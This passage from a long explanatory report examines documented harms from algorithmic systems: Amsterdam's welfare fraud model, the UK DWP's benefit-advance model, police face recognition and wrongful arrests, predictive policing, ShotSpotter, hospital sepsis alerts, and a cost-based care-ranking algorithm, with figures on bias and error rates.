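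All four measures also depend on the labels being correct. If staff had wrongly labelled some non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the model's flags against them would count as correct, and all four measures would understate the unfairness.

### From a fair test to an unfair pilot

In May 2022 the city tried the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the model did not use nationality or gender as inputs, it was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

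The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few public bodies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's. They wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between having a non-Western nationality and being labelled worth investigating, which left the model with less basis for treating characteristics common among migrants as warning signs.

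It seemed to work. The gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, stated that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at selecting which applications to investigate.

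However, the correction widened the gap in the false discovery rate. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction increased that difference too. The city did not notice this because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the model could treat migrants fairly as a whole but still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that unfairness would be harder to detect in smaller groups.

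In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had. Its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs, so it had lost the advantage it showed in testing. The bias also returned, this time against the opposite groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city stopped the project in November 2023.

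The model flagged too many people because the city had built it on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, then used it on ordinary applicants, of whom far fewer were. The first model's results for Dutch applicants give a rough idea of the effect. It caught 44% of those worth investigating and wrongly flagged 26% of the rest. If 70 of 1,000 applicants were worth investigating, it would flag 31 of them and about 240 of the other 930. That is about 270 flags, almost four times as many as caseworkers would raise if they flagged 7%, and only 11% would be correct.

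This shows why a threshold that looks sensible in training can be much too low in use. It does not reconstruct the pilot, which used the corrected model and produced flags about as precise as the caseworkers'. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city could easily have fixed this part of the problem by raising the threshold.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but would not necessarily have made the numbers equal for men and women or for Dutch and non-Dutch people. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The correction may have suited the applications of 2021 but not those of 2023. The reversed pattern matches the bias the city had found in its caseworkers, though this may be a coincidence.

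Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants. A gap of 22% would then mean it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men, and a difference at least that large would arise by luck about one time in ten. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of applicants, a 22% gap or larger would arise by luck only about one time in a hundred. A pilot of this size can show that a model flags too many people, but it is less reliable for comparing small groups.

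Published accounts also disagree about whether people still screened applications alongside the model. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers. The register describes staff checking the applications that the model had flagged, which may have caused the confusion.

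The strength of the finding that the model was no better than a caseworker depends on whether both screened the same applications. If they did, the comparison was direct. If not, the city compared the model's results in 2023 with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, and a change in the applicants could explain some of the difference between them.

Outsiders know this much about Smart Check because the city was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but they saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

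### Should the city have tried at all?

De Zwart thought not. He accepted that Amsterdam had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI, but called the project "fundamentally a bad idea", because the city was judging people by data on past behaviour when nobody could predict what they would do. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had written in March 2022 that the city should drop the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some inputs, including age, but went ahead.

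Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk profiling unless they can guarantee that it will not discriminate. Amsterdam's model passed the city's main bias test shortly before it failed in use, so it is hard to see how a city could give that guarantee.

Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that by ending the pilot, the city had chosen to go back to caseworkers its own test had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. The city promised a report on bias in the human process but had repeatedly postponed it when the journalists published their account in June 2025.

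Berkers is right that ending the pilot did not end the discrimination. But as configured in the pilot, Smart Check sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did and was no more likely to be right about them, so more people were investigated needlessly. Going back to caseworkers was an improvement on that version of the model, even if they were just as biased, because the number of people affected matters as well as how evenly the burden falls.

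It is still unknown whether a version with a higher threshold would have done better than the caseworkers. To find out, the city would have needed to have the model and the caseworkers screen the same applications, and to investigate some that neither had flagged. This test would not have satisfied de Zwart, whose objection does not depend on how well the model works.

It also would not have resolved some council members' objection that the money could do more good elsewhere. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, recalled discussing whether the city could have hired more people to contact residents in person instead. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

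### Britain's benefit models

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has kept using its main model despite finding large disparities between groups. The model checks requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan to support a claimant until regular payments arrive, and DWP paid 1.4 million of them, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. When the model rates a request as high risk, a staff member reviews it and decides whether to pay.

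DWP mixes some low-risk requests in with the high-risk ones and does not tell staff that the model selected a case or how the case scored. This should make staff less likely to refuse a request merely because a computer flagged it. Including low-risk requests also gives DWP results for cases that the model would have let through, which Amsterdam may have lacked in its pilot.

An early internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request. DWP then published a fuller assessment itself, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It compares how often the model flagged each group, and how often staff went on to refuse the advance, with the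 same figures for a reference group:

| Group | Reference group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that staff agreed with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

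The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to agree that something was wrong in the older group's cases. The older group therefore fared worse on all four of Amsterdam's measures. The model was 49 times as likely to flag people over 65, but they made up only 0.1% of the cases.

Whether the model was fair to non-UK nationals depends on the measure. Its flags were about as accurate for them as for UK nationals, so it was fair by false discovery rate. But it flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, and no more accurately, so it must also have wrongly flagged at least 2.27 times as many of them per 1,000 requests. Amsterdam chose this second measure, and the gap here is much larger than the 30% difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants that the city set out to correct.

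DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It argued that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests can look like honest requests from a particular group. It also pointed out that the consequences of a wrong flag were usually mild. When staff approved a flagged request, the typical delay was one day. People who were refused an advance could ask again, and the refusal did not end their benefit claim. These consequences are much less serious than a home visit from an investigator in Amsterdam.

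However, the assessment counted a flag as correct whenever staff refused the advance, even if the refusal was wrong. It also covered only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered DWP's optional questions about the others. DWP treated nationality as unprotected, although the Equality Act includes it in the definition of race.

The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, also looked into the model. It closed its inquiry in August 2026 after DWP showed it classified evidence that nationality was not one of the risk factors, according to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The IMA was satisfied that European citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. But leaving nationality out of a model is weak evidence that the model is fair. Smart Check did not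 use nationality either, and DUO's system, which used only three inputs, singled out an ethnic minority. The public figures for non-UK nationals do not separate Europeans from others, so they cannot be used to check the IMA's conclusion.

DWP's evidence that the model works is also limited. It calculates that flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as randomly chosen ones. That is better than the result for Rotterdam's model, but it doesn't show whether the model is better than an experienced member of staff. It also doesn't show how many flags are right. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, for example, only about 6% of flagged requests would be.

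The model's direct savings have been small. In December 2025 Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. In the letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), he also acknowledged that DWP does not check a random sample of advances to measure fraud. It infers the level from wider statistics, which put it between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve this kind of fraud, but most of any fall must have come from other controls or from deterrence.

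DWP has since moved to a use of AI closer to Amsterdam's. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a model to choose which existing claims to review. DWP said that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the system could disadvantage some claimants. These checks, known as Targeted Case Reviews, can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*.

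A few weeks earlier, an MP had asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals proved justified, and how the results differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That answer would still be true if a model selected claims for review and some of those reviews led to fraud investigations. Amsterdam's staff also made the final decisions, but the model had already influenced who would face an investigation.

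## What harm has AI done in policing?

Police, like benefits agencies, use AI to pick a few people or places out of a large number. Mistakes with face recognition have put innocent people in jail for months. Testers have also measured face recognition more thoroughly than anything else police use, so its accuracy in tests can be compared with what happened to people. Software that predicts where crime will happen, or listens for gunshots, affects whole neighbourhoods, and its harm is harder to trace to individuals.

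### Searching a database and scanning a crowd

In a database search, an officer compares an image of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera, with stored photographs of known people. The software converts each face into a set of numbers, calculates how similar the sets are, and lists the closest faces. An officer then decides whether any of them is the suspect. Some systems list only faces that score above a threshold. Without a threshold, the software always lists somebody, even if the suspect is not in the database and everyone on the list is innocent.

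In live face recognition, cameras scan the faces of everyone who walks past and compare them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a face matches someone on the list with a score above a set threshold, nearby officers get an alert and can stop the person within seconds.

Both kinds of search produce more false matches as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100 million comparisons. A search for someone who is not in the database would produce a false match about 0.2% of the time with 180,000 photographs, and about 17% of the time with 19 million. For live cameras, the number of comparisons is the number of passers-by multiplied by the length of the watchlist. With 10,000 people on the list, one passer-by in 10,000 would set off a false alert, or 300 in every 3 million faces scanned. Real errors are less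 evenly spread, because some people have more lookalikes than others. A larger database is also likely to contain a closer lookalike, who is harder for an officer to rule out.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has represented several people arrested after a false match. Its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in one of their lawsuits lists 15 such cases in the US that it knew of by July 2026. The list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, the Kentucky man whose suit a judge allowed to proceed in November, so the total may be 16.

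Counts of false arrests based on face matches differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. New York's police deny having made any such arrests, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*, but the ACLU lists one there.

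The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because people do not always learn that a face match led police to them. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler) describes how a bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police about the software, but told two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Police did not mention face recognition when they applied for a warrant.

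Nobody knows how many facial recognition searches US police make, so there is no national error rate. Detroit is one of the few places where the number is known. Its police made 100 searches in 2023, and one led to the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. A single case is too little to base an estimate on, though one known wrongful arrest per 100 searches would be a very high rate.

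### From a poor image to an arrest

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing the police who had him arrested in 2024. The following account comes mainly from his complaint, which gives only his side but quotes police notes and the warrant.

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used a mobile phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. In the photographs, the man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator sent other agencies images, apparently these photographs rather than stills exported from the video. A sergeant at the sheriff's office ran them through face recognition and reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features".

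The 93% score measures how similar two images are, not the chance that they show the same person. With tens of millions of photographs to search, several innocent people might score that high. The investigator apparently did not ask how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

The investigator phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The investigator did not check the footage for the scar or record the call in the case file.

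Police then showed six photographs, including Dillon's, to the restaurant manager, who had been busy during the incident, but never to the girl. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and police normally choose the other photographs to resemble the suspect they already have. An innocent lookalike is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, so the manager's choice was not independent confirmation. Witnesses picked the wrong person from a set of photographs in more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases.

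The investigator also had evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the man. The manager had told him that the man was a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours away. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the day before or after. Police could have asked McDonald's for older footage or, since the man seemed to have ordered online, for mobile order records, but apparently did neither.

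The warrant application included the 93% match and the manager's identification. It left out Dillon's denial and the licence plate search. Jacksonville Today (2026) reports that it also left out the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant, and police arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

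The police force's rules classed a face match as only a lead but did not specify what evidence an officer needed before asking for a warrant.

In another case, the face recognition software may have made no mistake. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, sought the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, for bank fraud, and she spent more than five months in custody. In March 2026 the police chief admitted that a neighbouring force had run a search on the photograph from a fake identity card used in the fraud. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed the other force had also searched for the person in the surveillance pictures. A fraudster can put someone else's photograph on a fake card, so even a correct match would not have shown who committed the fraud. The chief banned his officers from using other forces'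 face recognition.

More than 20 US jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition. Detroit and Indiana instead forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. That rule would probably have prevented Dillon's arrest. The judge in the Osorio case refused to give the detective immunity at this stage, and saw "good reason" to think that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio.

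### British tests of database search

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reports a test of the software used for these searches. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 images.

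When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The researchers also made 3,914 searches for people who were not in it. The table gives the share of those searches that returned at least one wrong face, with the detection rate for comparison:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
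| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false matches, but it missed more Black people who were in the database than white people. At 0.80 it found almost everyone, but searches for Black women produced a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for Black men.

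These percentages describe the person police are looking for, but the person harmed is the innocent one whose photograph comes up, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity. Police search mostly for men. Assuming a mix of suspects like that in British arrest figures, the laboratory estimated that at a threshold of 0.70, men would make up about 72% of the top-ranked wrong faces and Black women 9%.

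Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and that the chiefs reversed the change the following month after forces complained about getting fewer leads. Some of the lost leads may have been correct and many were probably wrong, but the published figures do not separate them.

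The Home Office would not reveal the current threshold, but its *Summary* (2025) puts the detection rate at the police setting at over 99%. This suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, and the test found large differences between groups at those thresholds.

The test cannot show how often real searches go wrong. The police database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which increases the risk of a false match, and the volunteers' photographs were much clearer than most surveillance stills. The researchers also did not test the human review that the Home Office relies on, in which a trained operator and then an investigator check each possible match and look for other evidence. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody had counted how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

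The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), whose members oversee local forces, concluded that police had started using the technology without adequate safeguards. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the software dates from 2020 and that its maker has updated it several times since. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned to start using it in 2026.

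### Live cameras in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses different software for live cameras. US government tests had shown that it was among the better algorithms, but the police wanted to know how it performed in operational conditions, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). The National Physical Laboratory (2023) found that, at a match threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. At that threshold, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at 0.60, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often.

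According to the Met's annual report, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. Police made 962 arrests. False alerts were 0.0003% of the faces scanned, or 0.5% of the alerts. At a rate of one in 6,000 faces, the Met would have had more than 500 false alerts. It had far fewer at least partly because it uses a stricter threshold of 0.64, which also means it misses more of the people it is looking for. The Met does not know how many it missed.

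Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias reliably, especially since nobody recorded the ethnicity of everyone who walked past, but they don't rule out bias either.

Police argue that the cameras find wanted people whom officers would otherwise miss, with little burden on everyone else. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls. These figures are much better than anything available for database searches in the US. An officer who stops someone in the street can also check their identity on the spot. But the arrest total does not show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway.

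In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, as his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. He says they held him for 30 minutes.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court, which ruled against them on 21 April 2026. Page explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the judges had to decide whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. This is separate from whether the software is accurate or fair, and the judges noted that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial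 discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, welcomed the ruling as a victory for public safety. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal. The government had already announced in January that it would pay for 40 more camera vans, bringing the total in England and Wales to 50.

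### Unlawful searches in Buenos Aires

The main harm from live face recognition in Buenos Aires was unlawful searching, which error-free software would not have prevented. The city began using the technology in 2019 and could lawfully search only for fugitives on a national list. In 2022, a court ordered a technical examination after two civil society groups, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge. The examination uncovered searches on more than 15,000 other people, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount. Accurate software makes this kind of abuse more effective because it is better at finding people the authorities had no right to look for.

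Errors in the fugitive list also led police to detain the wrong person. In 2019 they held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over a robbery committed by someone else with the same name. The cameras had recognised him correctly, but officials had entered his identity number on the list by mistake.

A judge suspended the system in April 2022, and another ruled it unconstitutional that September. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2023 but allowed the city to restart the system if it first put safeguards in place.

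### Predicting where crime will happen

Some police forces have used software to decide where to patrol. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, used the type, place and time of past reported crimes to predict where crimes would occur during a particular shift. It marked each predicted location on a map as a square 500 feet (about 150 metres) on each side.

In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of the news site The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that policing software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries. Sankin and Mattu looked only at places that police had not patrolled, so deterrence by officers cannot explain the low rates.

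A low success rate does not prove that the software was worse than the alternatives, because serious crime is rare in any one small square during any one shift. A fair test would compare its predictions with the same number of squares chosen by a crime analyst. George Mohler and colleagues did this in randomised trials with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, published in 2015. They found that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime and that it predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did, although even predictions twice as good as an analyst's could be wrong almost every time. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, and nobody ran a similar comparison in Plainfield.

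In Plainfield the direct harm was probably small. A police captain said officers had rarely, if ever, used the predictions, which cost the city US$20,500 in the first year. A larger analysis by The Markup in 2021 found that, across 38 places, the software tended to direct patrols to neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poorer residents. Extra patrols can record more crime there and so influence later predictions. But the journalists did not find a strong link between the predictions and arrests. Their data came from an unsecured server, and PredPol's chief executive called it erroneous and incomplete.

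Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company that made it, later renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and acquired its patents. SoundThinking also sells its own patrol-planning tool, ResourceRouter.

### Listening for gunshots

ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's best-known product, uses microphones on buildings and lampposts to pick up loud bangs. Software locates each one by comparing when the sound reached different microphones. A SoundThinking employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police.

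Chicago's Office of Inspector General, an independent city watchdog, examined 50,176 alerts of possible gunfire from January 2020 to May 2021. Police records showed evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Officers linked at least 1,056 stops to alerts. Some officers also cited frequent alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search someone. Residents could therefore come under suspicion because of alerts that were unrelated to them and might have been triggered by something other than gunfire.

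New York City's comptroller, its chief financial officer, published a similar audit in 2024. In the months it sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. Results for June 2023 were typical:

| Result of police response | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Could not be confirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Found not to be a shooting | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

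The company replied to both audits that a lack of evidence does not mean that nobody fired a gun. A shooter may miss and pick up the cartridge cases, or police may not find them. This is a fair point, and it means that the share of New York alerts that were gunfire could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts were, to 95%, if all of them were. Because the audits only measured how often officers found evidence of gunfire, they cannot show how many alerts were false.

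The company's own accuracy figure of 97%, from a study it paid for, has the opposite weakness because it counts an alert as correct unless the police report a mistake. Officers who find an empty street usually cannot tell whether the alert was wrong.

People can be seriously harmed when prosecutors treat an alert as proof. Michael Williams, a Chicago man in his sixties, spent almost a year in jail on a murder charge that relied heavily on ShotSpotter evidence. In 2021, prosecutors asked a judge to dismiss the case because they had insufficient evidence.

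Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024. New York's comptroller advised against renewing the city's contract without a fuller study, but the police department argued that the alerts lead officers to shootings nobody has reported, and it renewed the contract for three years that December.

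## What harm has AI done in health and social care?

Fraud models and face searches mostly harm people they wrongly flag, but AI systems in health and social care can also harm people they miss. An alarm may fail to go off for a patient with an infection, or a low score may leave a disabled person alone for most of the day. Harm from a missed case is harder to prove, since a patient who gets worse after a missed warning might have got worse anyway. Hospitals now also use AI to write up consultations, and patients ask chatbots for medical advice, but systems that score patients and ration care have the longest record of failure.

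### Missing the sick

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Prompt antibiotics save lives, so many American hospitals use software to watch for sepsis. One of the most common models comes from Epic Systems, which also supplies hospitals with electronic records. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold.

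Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where guessing would give 0.5. The model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It performed similarly at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the outside tests, which covered more than 900,000 patients, and found an AUC of 0.65.

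These poor results don't show that the model injured anyone. It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis at Michigan, but doctors promptly gave 1,030 of them antibiotics anyway. The other 679 would probably have waited just as long without the model, unless the lack of an alert made staff less vigilant, which the study did not measure. The loss of staff time is more certain, since only 183 of the patients the model flagged, or one for every 38 flagged stays, had sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly.

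Epic brought out a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set each threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases:

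| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision at the four health systems | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, and this time testing confirmed Epic's own figures, but staff still get a lot of false alarms. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits in the test involved sepsis. The model flagged roughly 190 of the 1,000, including 25 of the sepsis cases, and missed the other 16. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied between hospitals from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so one hospital's setting could work badly at another.

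The 60% figure leaves out the cases that developed fastest. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so a model that caught 60% of the rest caught about 42% of the total.

These figures count each visit once, but a nurse may get several alerts about the same patient. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately, only 2% to 4% of those above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats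 for a few hours.

For the patients it caught, the second version typically gave a warning between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors ordered an antibiotic or a test that suggested they suspected sepsis. Such warnings could save lives if staff acted on them, and randomised trials have found that some other medical AI improves care. But accuracy studies compare alerts with diagnoses, so they cannot show whether the model helped or harmed patients.

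The same limit applies to an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. Its developers trained it to predict death in hospital from a patient's last five sets of vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen level. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that auditors working for the Inter-American Development Bank examined 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil. The system predicted that 31.2% of the men would die, and 17.4% did. For women the figures were 26.2% and 12.3%.

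The developers had chosen to predict about twice as many deaths as occurred, because a false alarm is usually less dangerous than a missed patient. The larger problem was that the system made more errors for some groups than others. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of its alarms about men were correct, but only 39.3% of those about women. It also missed young women in danger at a rate 43% above the audit's benchmark. Changing the alarm threshold could not have fixed both problems, because the system was worse at identifying which young women were in danger. The auditors recommended warning staff about this and recalibrating the model.

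There are two reasons for caution about the gap. Few of the 2,874 patients can have been young people who died, so the percentages for that age group are probably based on small numbers. The hospital was also already using the system, so if an alert led staff to save a patient's life, the audit would have counted the alert as wrong because the patient survived. The audit did not trace any injury or death to the unequal accuracy it found.

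### Ranking the wrong need

Many US hospitals run care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to rank patients. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used commercial algorithm at a large teaching hospital. More than a quarter of the patients were on Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities.

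The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance records, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital treated predicted cost as a measure of need. It automatically put patients in the top 3% forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

The algorithm used cost as a proxy target, a recorded quantity that stands in for what matters to the service. Sick people usually cost more than healthy ones, but Black patients cost about US$1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients were more likely to be poor and to have trouble getting to a doctor, and the researchers also pointed to mistrust and to unequal treatment by doctors. Because Black patients received less care, their costs were lower, and the algorithm ranked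 them as healthier than they were.

Suppose the programme takes patients whose predicted cost is at least US$12,000, and each chronic illness adds US$3,000 to the prediction. A white patient with four illnesses qualifies. If the prediction for a Black patient with the same four illnesses is US$1,800 lower, at US$10,200, that patient needs a fifth illness to qualify. The real gap was similar, as Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

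This algorithm would have passed a model test, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The fault was in the choice of what to predict. The researchers showed this by training new models on the same hospital's records with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the top-ranked group when the target was total cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

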